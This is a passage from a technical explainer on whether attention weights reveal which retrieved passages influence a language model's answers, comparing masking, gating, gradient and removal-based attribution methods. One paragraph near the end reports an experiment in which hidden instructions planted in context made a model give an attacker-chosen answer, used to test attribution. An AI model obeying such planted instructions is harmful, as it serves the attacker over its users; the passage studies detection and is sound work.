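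Amplifying U while keeping P is close to a direct test of displaced attention, because it restores the full weight on the rest of the prompt without removing the added text. It clearly helped in Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2 XL with both short and long text, and in Pythia with short text. So displacement in these heads reduces support for the right answer in some models, but restoring the lost weight usually helps only a little. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 XL, where the added text had taken the most attention.

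Removing the content of the unrelated text from the heads' output and amplifying the rest improved Mistral's predictions, but the benefit came from the amplification. Removing that content alone made the predictions worse, and amplifying the heads' whole output, unrelated text included, helped more than doing both. An engineer who tested only the combination might wrongly conclude that the content of the unrelated text had hurt the predictions.

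A different test shows that the content does matter in some models. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the keys and values of the unrelated text with those of neutral filler. The heads' total attention to that part of the prompt changed by at most 0.005, but the right answer became more likely in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL with both short and long text. A passage's total on an attention map would have been almost the same before and after this change. (Attention may have shifted between individual words within the passage.)

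*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) also tests the two operations separately, in a model that controls a robot. One masks attention to the first token, and the other sets that token's value vector to zero, which removes its contribution without redistributing the attention. Masking changed the robot's final action less than zeroing did from all 15 starting states, although on average it changed the attention layers' immediate output more. The size of the immediate change was therefore a poor guide to the effect on the model's behaviour.

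### Accuracy on longer tasks

Kukreja and colleagues then tested masking as a fix on four tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC consist of arithmetic problems with irrelevant information added. Each HotpotQA question comes with two supporting passages and several other Wikipedia paragraphs, and each PubMedQA question comes with a relevant medical abstract and some irrelevant ones. For each model, they used simple factual questions to select about ten intrusion heads, again excluding heads that retrieve answers. On all four tasks, they masked the same heads' attention from the last position to the context.

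They compared this with an *oracle patch*. At every step of the response, it replaces the entire residual stream at the last position with its value from a run without the distractors. It is called an oracle because it needs that clean run, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

| Task | Lost accuracy recovered by masking about ten heads | By masking twenty heads, including retrieval heads | By oracle patch |
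|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The oracle's success is weak evidence of where the distraction arises. In Llama, the patch inserts the clean run's state just before the last two of 32 layers. The clean run has done nearly all its computation by then, so inserting its state is close to inserting its answer. The patch also isn't an upper limit on recovery. On GSM-IC, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in predicting the first token of the answer was 57.8 percent without distractors, 40.8 percent with them and 65.6 percent with the patch.

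Recovering 57 percent by masking about 1 percent of a model's heads would be a more useful result, but the numbers have problems. The paper's appendix gives 45.3 percent for PubMedQA instead of 63.3, and its table of accuracies matches the lower figure, which would reduce the overall average to 52.4 percent. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models.

The results on HotpotQA, the task closest to RAG, also depend strongly on the number of added passages. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

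| Model | No added passages | Four added | Four added, masked | Eight added | Eight added, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 | 44 | 18 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 | 42 | 24 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 | 36 | 18 | 38 |

With the mask, all four models did better with eight added passages than with four, even though eight lowered accuracy much more without it. Differences between the samples may be part of the reason. Every accuracy without the mask is an even percentage, as we would expect from 50 questions, but some with the mask are odd, such as 47 percent. A single run on 50 questions can't produce an odd percentage, so those results must come from a different number of questions or an average of several runs.

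All the masked accuracies are even numbers in two settings, HotpotQA with four added passages and PubMedQA with two added abstracts. The mask raised accuracy there by an average of 0.5 points and 1 point, respectively. With six or eight added passages on HotpotQA, it raised accuracy by 18 to 34 points in every model. These larger gains may be real, but confirming them would require a test on the same questions with and without the mask. Even then, 50 questions would be a small sample, with a standard error of about 7 points when accuracy is near 50 percent.

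### Why a small mask could work where a broad one failed

Even if the gains from masking ten heads hold up, they can't be compared directly with the small effect of masking the whole middle block, because the two experiments measured different things. Judged by the right answer's logit on the factual questions, the ten-head mask also failed. In Llama, it raised the logit by only 0.009 with short text and 0.015 with long text, compared with losses of 1.45 and 1.88.

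A larger rise in this logit doesn't predict better accuracy either. Masking twenty heads, including those that retrieve answers, raised the logit in Llama by about 0.15, but recovered only about half as much accuracy across the four tasks as masking ten. The accuracy gains therefore probably don't come from reversing the loss of support used to identify the heads, at least in Llama.

A more likely explanation is that the downstream distractors cause errors in a different way. A Wikipedia paragraph in HotpotQA may contain a name or date that could pass for the answer, whereas "Computers are useful" doesn't suggest another capital. Blocking direct attention to the paragraph could lower the score of a wrong answer, as in the bridge example, where masking the railway passage removes the support for "1890". The edits to head outputs on the factual questions fit this explanation, since removing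 the added text's contribution lowered the distractor words' logits in every model. When the right and wrong answers have close scores, even a small reduction in the wrong answer's score can correct an error.

The choice of heads also affects how well the model uses helpful context. When the context stated the answer, masking the twenty intrusion heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.007 to 0.024, while masking heads that scored highly only for retrieval lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189. Sparing the retrieval heads would therefore help on HotpotQA, where the model needs the supporting passages. Losing retrieval heads can't explain why the broad mask did so little on the factual questions, because those prompts contained no helpful context.

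An experiment could test this account by applying the ten-head mask to the same questions, once with unrelated passages and once with hard distractors of equal length, and recording the scores of the right answer and the competing answers. If the account is correct, the mask should mainly lower the competing answers' scores, and should help more with the hard distractors.

The mask also can't determine which passages are relevant, so somebody has to specify which positions it should block. This is a problem for RAG, where a search system normally returns a mixture of relevant and unrelated passages without labels. When Kukreja and colleagues put unrelated text and the answer in the same prompt, masking the twenty heads' attention to all of the context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

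The main accuracy results come from four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from distractors the researchers added under controlled conditions. The larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were tested only with the oracle patch. Base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, but the models used in RAG systems generally have. When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, only six of the ten selected heads were the same, and when the context contained long unrelated text, masking the new set slightly lowered the right answer's logit. No independent team appears to have replicated the results yet.

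## Attention without influence, and influence without attention

In the experiments by Kukreja and colleagues, unrelated text lowered the right answer's score even though the heads that attend to answers gave that text only about 1 percent of their attention. Text can also attract a lot of attention without any visible effect, as Santana and Vico (2026) found in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, a study of what a model does when its tools stop working.

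### A scrambled message

Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks that depended on a command-line tool, and made the tool return an error every time. They inserted a message after the model had tried at least five times and its next-word predictions had become much less certain. They ran each task six times, once with no message and once with each of five messages.

| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Runs abandoned | Average attempts |
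|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% | 33.2 |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% | 32.7 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% | 26.7 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% | 31.0 |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% | 33.3 |

In the reassuring messages, the experimenters told the model that it hadn't caused the failure and that it could stop. The scrambled message had the same words as the first-person version in random order, so vocabulary and length can't explain the difference between the two. The scrambled message drew more attention than any other, but the model gave up no more often than it did with no message.

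Message length explains most of the attention pattern at least as well as surprising wording, which is Santana and Vico's explanation. Among the four coherent messages, attention rises with the number of words, at about 0.010 to 0.012 per word. Only the scrambled message is higher, at 0.015 per word. Length can also raise a passage's total in a RAG attention map that adds up the weights over each passage, because a longer passage has more tokens.

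The 8 percent figure comes from four runs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. The attention figures cover only 36 tasks, because in the other 14 at least one of the five runs never met the conditions for inserting a message. The behavioural figures cover all 50 tasks, so runs in which no message arrived dilute any effect. Santana and Vico also tried only one scrambled order. The results are good evidence that the scrambled message had less effect than the coherent one, but it may still have had a small effect.

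The attention figures also cover only one layer, averaged over its heads and the last 50 tokens the model had generated. Some heads may have attended to the messages in a way that did predict the model's behaviour.

Santana and Vico conclude that the amount of attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behavioural effect. The scrambled message supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The experiment does not show that it is unnecessary, because every message received at least a quarter of the attention, so there was no case of a message working with little attention.

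### A gate between attention and output

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, build the difference between attending to a passage and using it into the model itself. They multiply each weighted value αⱼvⱼ in a head's output by a gate gⱼ, which gives

o = Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

The gate's value ranges from a fixed minimum, 0.05 by default, to 1. The model computes it from the current query and the item's key, and learns to do so from the training task, without labels for which items to suppress. Yu and Ha don't rescale the weights afterwards, so closing the gate on one passage doesn't amplify the others the way attention masking would.

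In the first bridge example, a gate of 0.1 on the railway passage would reduce that passage's contribution to the margin from 0.60 to 0.06. The margin would fall from 0.27 to −0.27 and the answer would change to "1964", but the attention weights would still be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Yu and Ha tested the gate on HotpotQA with RoBERTa, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it. The model received a question and up to eight sentences, and had to rank the sentences that support the answer above the distractors. These are the average attention in a version with every gate fixed at 1 and the average gate in the version that learned them:

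| Sentence | Attention, gates fixed at 1 | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.0129 | 0.888 |
| Hard distractor | 0.0136 | 0.505 |
| Random distractor | 0.0194 | 0.467 |

Attention was highest on the random distractors, but the learned gates were highest on the supporting sentences. If both versions distributed their attention the same way, the gates would change the three weights to 0.0115, 0.0069 and 0.0091, with the supporting sentences highest. So the model had information about which sentences were useful, but its attention weights didn't reflect it.

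Using learned gates hardly improved the ranking of supporting sentences. Yu and Ha measured the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the first supporting sentence. It rose from 0.9111 to 0.9141 over five training runs, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.0084 without the gates and 0.0045 with them. They also ranked passages with FiD, a system that combines several retrieved passages, and one gate shared by all the passages did slightly better than separate gates, with an MRR of 0.6588 against 0.6574. The minimum gate value in those runs was 0.7, so a gate could remove at most 30 percent of a passage's contribution.

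#### Removing the non-supporting passages

In a smaller diagnostic test on HotpotQA, Yu and Ha set the contributions of chosen passages to zero. Passages that didn't support the answer had a combined weight of 0.70 after gating, and supporting passages had 0.24. Removing all the non-supporting contributions raised the MRR by 0.0034, from 0.5527. Moving a supporting passage from second to first place in about 7 of every 1,000 questions would produce the same gain.

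So the passages with most of the attention weight had almost no net effect on the ranking. But removing the *supporting* passages' contributions also lowered the MRR by only 0.0030. The natural explanation is that the model ranked passages mostly by other means, so removing any passages' contributions through this path made little difference. The 0.0034 change therefore isn't evidence that distractors in particular are harmless. It also doesn't show whether distractors cause wrong answers, because the model only ranks evidence and doesn't answer the question.

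The average could also hide larger effects that cancel out. Yu and Ha looked for these in the original FiD ranker, without gates, using 128 questions for each of three training runs. They tested all 32 combinations of keeping and removing the five passages with the most attention. They then calculated each passage's *Shapley value*, which is its average effect on the right passage's log-probability across every order of adding the passages. If either of two passages improves the log-probability by 1, and both together improve it no further, deleting just one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

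The rank correlation between attention and Shapley value was close to zero (−0.08). In 54 percent of the questions, the passage with the most attention made the right passage less likely. Among all five passages the figure was 50 percent, so a passage's ranking first for attention gave almost no indication of whether it helped.

Keeping the best combination for each question raised the MRR by 0.0425, more than ten times the 0.0034 gain in the removal test. Some gain was almost certain, because Yu and Ha used the right answer to pick the best of 32 options, one of which was to keep everything. Still, the result suggests that individual passages mattered more than the removal test indicated. The correlation covers only the five most-attended passages, so it doesn't show whether a heavily attended passage matters more than one the model almost ignores.

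### Choosing heads by what they contribute

Researchers can also pick the wrong heads to study if they rank them by attention. Gema and colleagues developed their contribution score for questions whose answer doesn't appear word for word in the relevant sentence. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds nothing to the logit of the right answer, "Yuki". Another gives "Eiffel Tower" only 0.08 of its attention but adds 1.3 to that logit.

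For each position j, the score uses the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit,

φⱼ = αⱼ Wxⱼ·u

where u is the direction of the answer token. If the relevant sentence has n tokens and the whole prompt has N, the score is

Σ φⱼ (inside the sentence) − [n / (N − n)] Σ φⱼ (outside it)

averaged over the answer tokens that the model got right. The fraction scales the rest of the prompt down to the length of the sentence. A head that promotes "Yuki" equally from everywhere therefore scores zero.

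The score therefore measures concentration, not total contribution. In an illustrative example, the sentence's 12 tokens add 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. After scaling, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head gets a high score of about 4.5 even though more than 90 percent of its support for "Yuki" comes from outside the sentence. The score is useful for finding heads that specialise in retrieval, but it doesn't trace an answer to its source.

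The older method gives a head a higher score for attending to the word that the model outputs, so its best head scored 0.97 on questions with literal answers and 0.03 on questions with non-literal answers.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by contribution did far more damage than disabling 50 chosen by the older method. With only five heads disabled, the overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.321 when the heads were chosen by contribution, but was 0.406 when they were chosen by the older method. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. In Qwen3-32B, disabling 50 heads chosen by contribution reduced the overlap to 0.077, while disabling 50 chosen by attention to the relevant sentence reduced it to 0.346.

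The advantage is smaller on other tasks. Gema and colleagues disabled the same heads on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and on BABILong, which requires following objects through a long story. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. But across six models and both tasks, disabling the heads chosen by contribution caused the largest drop in only six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the older method reduced accuracy more in three of the models.

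#### An objection about circularity

The score selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, so disabling them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues addressed this by disabling the 50 heads with the lowest scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer strongly but from outside the sentence. This had no more effect than disabling random heads.

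This control is weaker than it looks because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the relevant sentence but makes the right answer less likely, and disabling such a head should help. The lowest 50 may include both kinds. The models could still recall facts and do arithmetic without the top-scoring heads, which is more reassuring because it means the damage was fairly specific to using the prompt.

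The heads were disabled by replacing each one's query with an average. This only stops a head from directing its attention according to the question, and that was enough to destroy the answers. These heads therefore work through attention, even though the amount of attention isn't a reliable way to find them.

The contribution score does not replace an intervention either. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, from a run with the relevant sentence into a run without it. The ten heads with the largest patching effects included only two of the ten with the highest contribution scores in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Some disagreement is expected, because patching one head can miss heads that work together and the score ignores effects through later layers. In Gemma-3-27B, ranking by attention found heads that were more damaging to disable than those the contribution score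 found. The researchers tried correcting the score for later layers with a learned linear map, which closed much of the gap when they disabled 50 heads but made the selection worse when they disabled only a few. It is still unclear why this model is an exception.

### A route without attention weights

In some newer models, information can reach the answer without passing through an attention weight. The Qwen3.5 models combine ordinary attention layers with *linear-attention* layers, which compress the text so far into a running state of fixed size. In the simplest version, the state is a matrix S. Each token adds vⱼkⱼᵀ to it, and a later token with query q reads out Sq. Once the layer has added a passage to S, it no longer stores that passage separately, and it has no weights summing to 1 to display. In Santana and Vico's model, 24 of the 32 layers use linear attention, so their attention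 figures come from one of the other eight.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, an early draft from August 2026, Liu and Liu tested both routes in financial documents. For each of twelve American companies, they wrote a risk disclosure, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching, and placed it in a shortened annual report. They measured how much the disclosure changed the model's probability of recommending a sale, compared with the average for five neutral paragraphs of the same length. To lengthen the prompt, they added accounting and legal text unrelated to the company.

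The disclosure raised Qwen3.5-9B's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points in a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The effect was 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. At the two longest lengths, Liu and Liu couldn't distinguish it from the effect of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. Yet in a separate run, the model correctly answered questions about the disclosure's facts for all twelve companies at every length.

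Although the disclosure's effect became indistinguishable from noise, it evidently kept some influence that the main comparison was too coarse to detect. Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to almost certain default. The gap in selling probability between the mildest and most severe versions shrank from 23 points at 2,000 tokens to 4 points at 128,000. But the model still put pairs of versions in the right order 79 percent of the time, down from 93 percent, where guessing would give 50.

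Liu and Liu separated the two routes by transplanting the running state between matched documents. When they gave a document containing the disclosure a state that lacked it, about two thirds of the disclosure's influence disappeared, even though the attention layers could still read the disclosure in the text. Putting a state containing the disclosure into a document without it recreated nearly half of the influence, although the model had no disclosure to attend to.

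They then tested the other route by masking attention, and found an effect that was specific to the disclosure and similar in size. The difference between the two routes was not statistically significant. If the routes' effects were additive, removing the disclosure from the state and implanting it there should give the same fraction. The gap between two thirds and nearly half may mean the routes interact, or it may be noise.

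In an ordinary transformer, stopping every later position from attending to a passage, in every layer, cuts off the passage's content completely. In a model with a running state, the content can still reach later positions through that state. The passage may therefore still be responsible for the answer even if masking doesn't change it. Testing this requires changing the state or removing the passage from the prompt.

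The disclosure is relevant text that the model should have used, so the experiment offers a lesson about measurement rather than evidence of how distractors cause errors. In the bridge example, an engineer might ask the model what year the railway passage gives and get the correct reply, "1890". This would show that the model can find the year when asked, but not that the passage caused the wrong answer to the original question.

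### What doesn't follow from high or low attention

Suppose the attention map puts 70 percent of the weight on the passage about bread ovens. Santana and Vico's scrambled message is a reason not to infer that this passage changed the answer, or even that it changed the answer more than a passage with less attention did. If it did have an effect, the effect may not have been harmful, because in Yu and Ha's ranker the most-attended passage helped almost as often as it hurt. And even if a head attends strongly to the gold passage, the model may not need that head to find the right year.

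Low attention is no more reliable as evidence that a passage had no influence. In the one-head example, the railway passage contributes 0.60 with a weight of 0.2 and a push of 3. It would contribute the same amount with a weight of 0.02 and a push of 30. You can therefore use a small weight to limit a passage's possible direct contribution only if you know how large the push could be, and that limit applies only to one head reading from one position. To infer from attention alone that a passage had no influence, you would need weights of zero from every later position, in every head and layer, and a model with no running state.

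## Gradient scores and passage removal as ways to trace an answer to its source

Gradient attribution and passage removal both measure how a model's answer changes when a passage changes, so an engineer can use them if attention weights can't show how much the passage influenced the answer. The two methods' scores can differ a lot, especially when several passages contain the same wrong information.

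In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two meanings of tracing an answer to its source. *Contributive* attribution finds the text that caused the model to give the answer, which is what we need to diagnose a distraction. *Corroborative* attribution finds text that supports the answer. If the model answers "1890" because it misread the passage about the railway bridge, a contributive method should pick out that passage. A corroborative method might find nothing, since no passage gives 1890 as the year the road bridge opened.

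### When a local slope misses a large effect

Suppose that x scales the token vectors of the railway passage, so that x = 1 is the real passage and x = 0 is a blank, and that the probability of "1890" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10x − 4)))

The probability is 0.018 without the passage and 0.998 with it, so the passage has an effect of 0.98. The slope at x = 1 is 10p(1 − p), or 0.025. *Gradient times input* multiplies this slope by x, which is 1 here, so it gives the passage a score of 0.025, about a fortieth of its real effect. The curve is *saturated*, meaning that the probability is already so close to 1 that weakening the passage slightly barely changes it.

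Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope along the way from a baseline b to the real input. For a single input, the formula that Bastings and Filippova give becomes

score = (x − b) × (1/m) Σₖ f′(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

With b = 0 and m = 5 steps, the slopes are 1.05, 2.50, 1.05, 0.18 and 0.02, and their average is 0.96. More steps bring the score closer to 0.98. With several inputs and enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

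This accuracy requires one backward pass per step, and the result depends on the baseline. Bastings and Filippova mention vectors of zeros and repeated mask tokens as possible baselines. The intermediate steps also use inputs that don't correspond to any text, such as a point 40 percent of the way from the baseline to the passage.

Scoring the logit margin, 10x − 4, would be simpler in this example, since its slope is 10 everywhere. But that only avoids saturation at the output, and the softmax inside an attention head saturates too. If a head gives one position 0.99 of its attention, a small change in the attention scores hardly changes the weights, while a large change could shift the attention entirely to other positions.

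#### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate the results of activation patching. Patching the heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all 1,024 effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. For a head with output h, the estimated change in the margin m is

(h from the clean run − h from the distracted run) · ∂m/∂h

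with the gradient taken in the distracted run. This makes it a good way to choose heads for real patching, but it fails in the same way as other local slopes. In the saturated example, the slope at x = 0 predicts that adding the passage will raise the probability by 0.18, when the real increase is 0.98. The estimates for separate heads also add up by construction. They therefore can't reproduce a case like the fruit experiment, where two heads together recovered far more than the sum of their separate effects.

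The gap between a local slope and an averaged one can be large in real models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the heads and feed-forward blocks behind a model's behaviour. On four grammar tasks, gradient times input scored 1.10 to 1.26 and integrated gradients 1.10 to 1.27, where higher is better. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient times input scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. The identical scores suggest one common failure. These tests scored model components, so they don't show how often the same thing happens to scores for passages.

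### Gradients in a RAG system

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a method that uses gradients to attach citations to a RAG system's answers. MIRAGE first finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved documents. For each answer token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the simplest version, it keeps the tokens whose divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

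For each of these tokens, MIRAGE then finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. It calculates the gradient of

p(actual token) − p(alternative token)

with respect to every token vector in the documents, and takes the length of each gradient as that token's score. Finally, it cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens. In one illustration, the word "few" in a document leads the model to write "smaller" instead of "PC".

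Qi and colleagues compared these citations with human judgements on 1,144 question-answering examples in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4 percent of the time when it kept the top 5 percent of document tokens, or 86.7 percent after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. An 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document implies the answer agreed with them 68.0 percent of the time, or 84.2 percent with machine translation.

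These are good results for a method that needs no second model, but they measure corroborative attribution. The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether it had influenced the model. Qi and colleagues therefore treat this as a test of plausibility and don't claim that it shows their method is the most faithful. The passages that matter most for studying distraction are those that influenced the answer without supporting it, and a method that found one would score lower on agreement with these annotators.

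The length of a gradient, like value-norm weighting, has no sign, so MIRAGE could cite the road bridge passage for "1890" even if that passage made "1890" less likely. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector would add a sign.

Comparing the model's predictions with and without documents, as MIRAGE does, is still useful for diagnosis. If the model would have answered "1890" from its training alone, removing every document would barely change its prediction at that token, and there would be no reason to blame a passage.

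### Removing passages that repeat each other

The most direct removal test is *leave-one-out*, which removes each passage in turn and records how much the probability of the original answer falls. It works poorly when passages are redundant, such as when two passages state the same wrong date.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the wrong date |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.85 |
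| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the answer's probability by only 0.05, so leave-one-out suggests that neither matters much. Removing both lowers it by 0.80. The same problem arises when ablating one of two redundant attention heads, except that here the redundancy is between passages in the prompt.

The Shapley value, which Yu and Ha used on their ranker, avoids the problem because it averages over every order of adding the passages. With n passages, the value for passage i is

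φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other passages and f is the probability of the answer. With two passages, there are two orders. A passage raises the probability by 0.75 when added first (from 0.10 to 0.85) and by 0.05 when added second (from 0.85 to 0.90). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40, and the two values add up to the full effect of 0.80. Integrated gradients would also give each passage 0.40 if the model treated them identically and the baseline had the same effect as removing both.

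However, you can't predict the effect of removing one passage from its Shapley value alone. Suppose two passages mislead the model only in combination, so that the wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 with both and 0.10 otherwise. Each passage adds nothing when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second, so the Shapley values are again 0.40 each. Removing one passage would correct this error but would barely help with the duplicates. An engineer who wants to fix the answer therefore needs to test the removals directly, including removing passages together.

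Calculating exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of the passages, which means 32 runs for five passages and about a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs one run per passage, which still takes a lot of compute for long prompts. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by running some of the removals on a smaller model, but finds that the smaller this model is, the less its scores match those of the original model.

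### Random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite needs far fewer runs. It removes a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and records the probability that the model would still give its original response. After repeating this, usually 32 times, it fits a linear model that predicts the result based on which sources were present. Each source's coefficient is its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use individual sentences as sources, but the method also works with whole passages.

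In the example with two duplicates, the four possible subsets are equally likely. A linear fit to the probabilities gives each passage a coefficient of 0.40, the same as its Shapley value. The fit also predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 when both passages are present. ContextCite therefore fits the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

Thirty-two runs can be enough for many more sources than that because ContextCite assumes that most sources don't matter. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. In one example, the fit used 32 runs for a prompt with 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the response. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

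To show that few sources usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources whose removal changes the response's probability by at least a factor of two. This count misses passages that duplicate each other. In the example, removing only one of the two passages lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, so neither would count as relevant, although together they account for nearly the whole answer.

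#### More than two copies

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that their linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. Suppose that five passages give the same wrong date, and that the probability of that answer is 0.90 if at least one of them is present and 0.10 if none are. Adding a copy changes the probability only when the other four are absent, which happens in one in 16 random subsets. A linear fit to the probabilities therefore gives each copy a coefficient of 0.80/16, or 0.05. The five coefficients add up to 0.25, although removing all five passages lowers the probability by 0.80. The Shapley values would be 0.16 each, which add up to the full 0.80.

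With only 32 random removals, there is also a 36 percent chance that no run removes all five copies, in which case the fit shows no effect from any of them. Search systems often return several passages copied from the same page, so it makes sense to group near-identical passages before scoring them and to remove each group as a unit.

#### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: news summaries, HotpotQA and questions about Wikipedia articles. For each method, they measured how much the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random removals.

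With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Its reliability can therefore depend on the model, and we can't tell from the attention map alone whether it is reliable for a given model.

ContextCite also compares its plain fit with Kernel SHAP, which weights the random removals so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. The plain fit found sources whose removal had larger effects, especially when there were few runs. Shapley values may in theory handle duplicate sources better, but a noisy estimate of them can be worse than a simpler score.

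In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues knew the cause of the model's response because they had hidden instructions in the context that made it give an answer chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the method can find a single strong cause, which is easier than finding several weak or redundant ones.

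#### What removal can miss

Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. This is less of a problem when removing whole passages than when removing single sentences.

The method can also miss influence that passes through the model's own response. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may hardly affect the second sentence. A model that reasons at length before answering "1890" could have taken the year from the railway passage and stated it early in its reasoning. To trace the answer back to that passage, we'd have to score that earlier statement too.

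#### Pruning the prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. They asked the model a question, kept only the sources that had contributed most to its answer, and asked again. This improved answers in tests on 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that pruning the prompt to the sources of a wrong answer can help to correct it when the model found the right source but misread it because other text distracted it. Pruning wouldn't help in the bridge example, because the railway passage contributes the most to "1890" and would stay in the prompt. The improvement from pruning suggests that misreadings caused by distraction do occur, and the engineer suspects one when blaming the bread ovens. But pruning also shortens the prompt, which by itself explained most of the benefit of filtering in the experiments by Gao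 and colleagues.

### Measuring distraction from the model's answers

Both kinds of removal test need the original answer and the full prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, propose a simpler measure for a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They give the model the question and that one passage, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is

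1 − P(NO-RESPONSE)

A passage's score is one minus the probability that the model abstains after reading it. A passage about bread ovens scores 0.02 if the model abstains with probability 0.98, and one about the railway bridge scores 0.7 if that probability is 0.3. The test requires the probability of one output but no attention weights, gradients or other internal values, and the model doesn't have to write an answer.

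To check whether the scores predict errors, Amiraz and colleagues added one irrelevant passage to prompts that contained the gold passage. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, passages that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while passages that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results also had higher scores than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, raised the scores of the top irrelevant passages further. A better search system may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but ones that are more misleading.

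Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of the passage that doesn't depend much on the model. Their evidence is mixed. The rank correlations between models' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, which leaves room for large differences. One passage, which mentions a common but false belief that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The Falcon model answered with that film even when the gold passage was also in the prompt.

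Because the test uses one passage at a time, duplicates don't mask each other's effects, and each would get a high score. For the same reason, the test can't detect passages that mislead a model only in combination. A high score also doesn't prove that the passage caused a particular wrong answer, since the model might answer from memory despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for the same question about equally, so their ranking would still be valid. That argument doesn't cover the fixed cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, which apply to passages from different questions.

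#### Abstaining and answering wrongly

The measure depends on how readily the model abstains, which varies widely. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested Gemma3-27B on trivia questions that it could answer without documents. They added one document to each prompt and compared the base model with the instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Document added | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
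|---|---|---|---|---|
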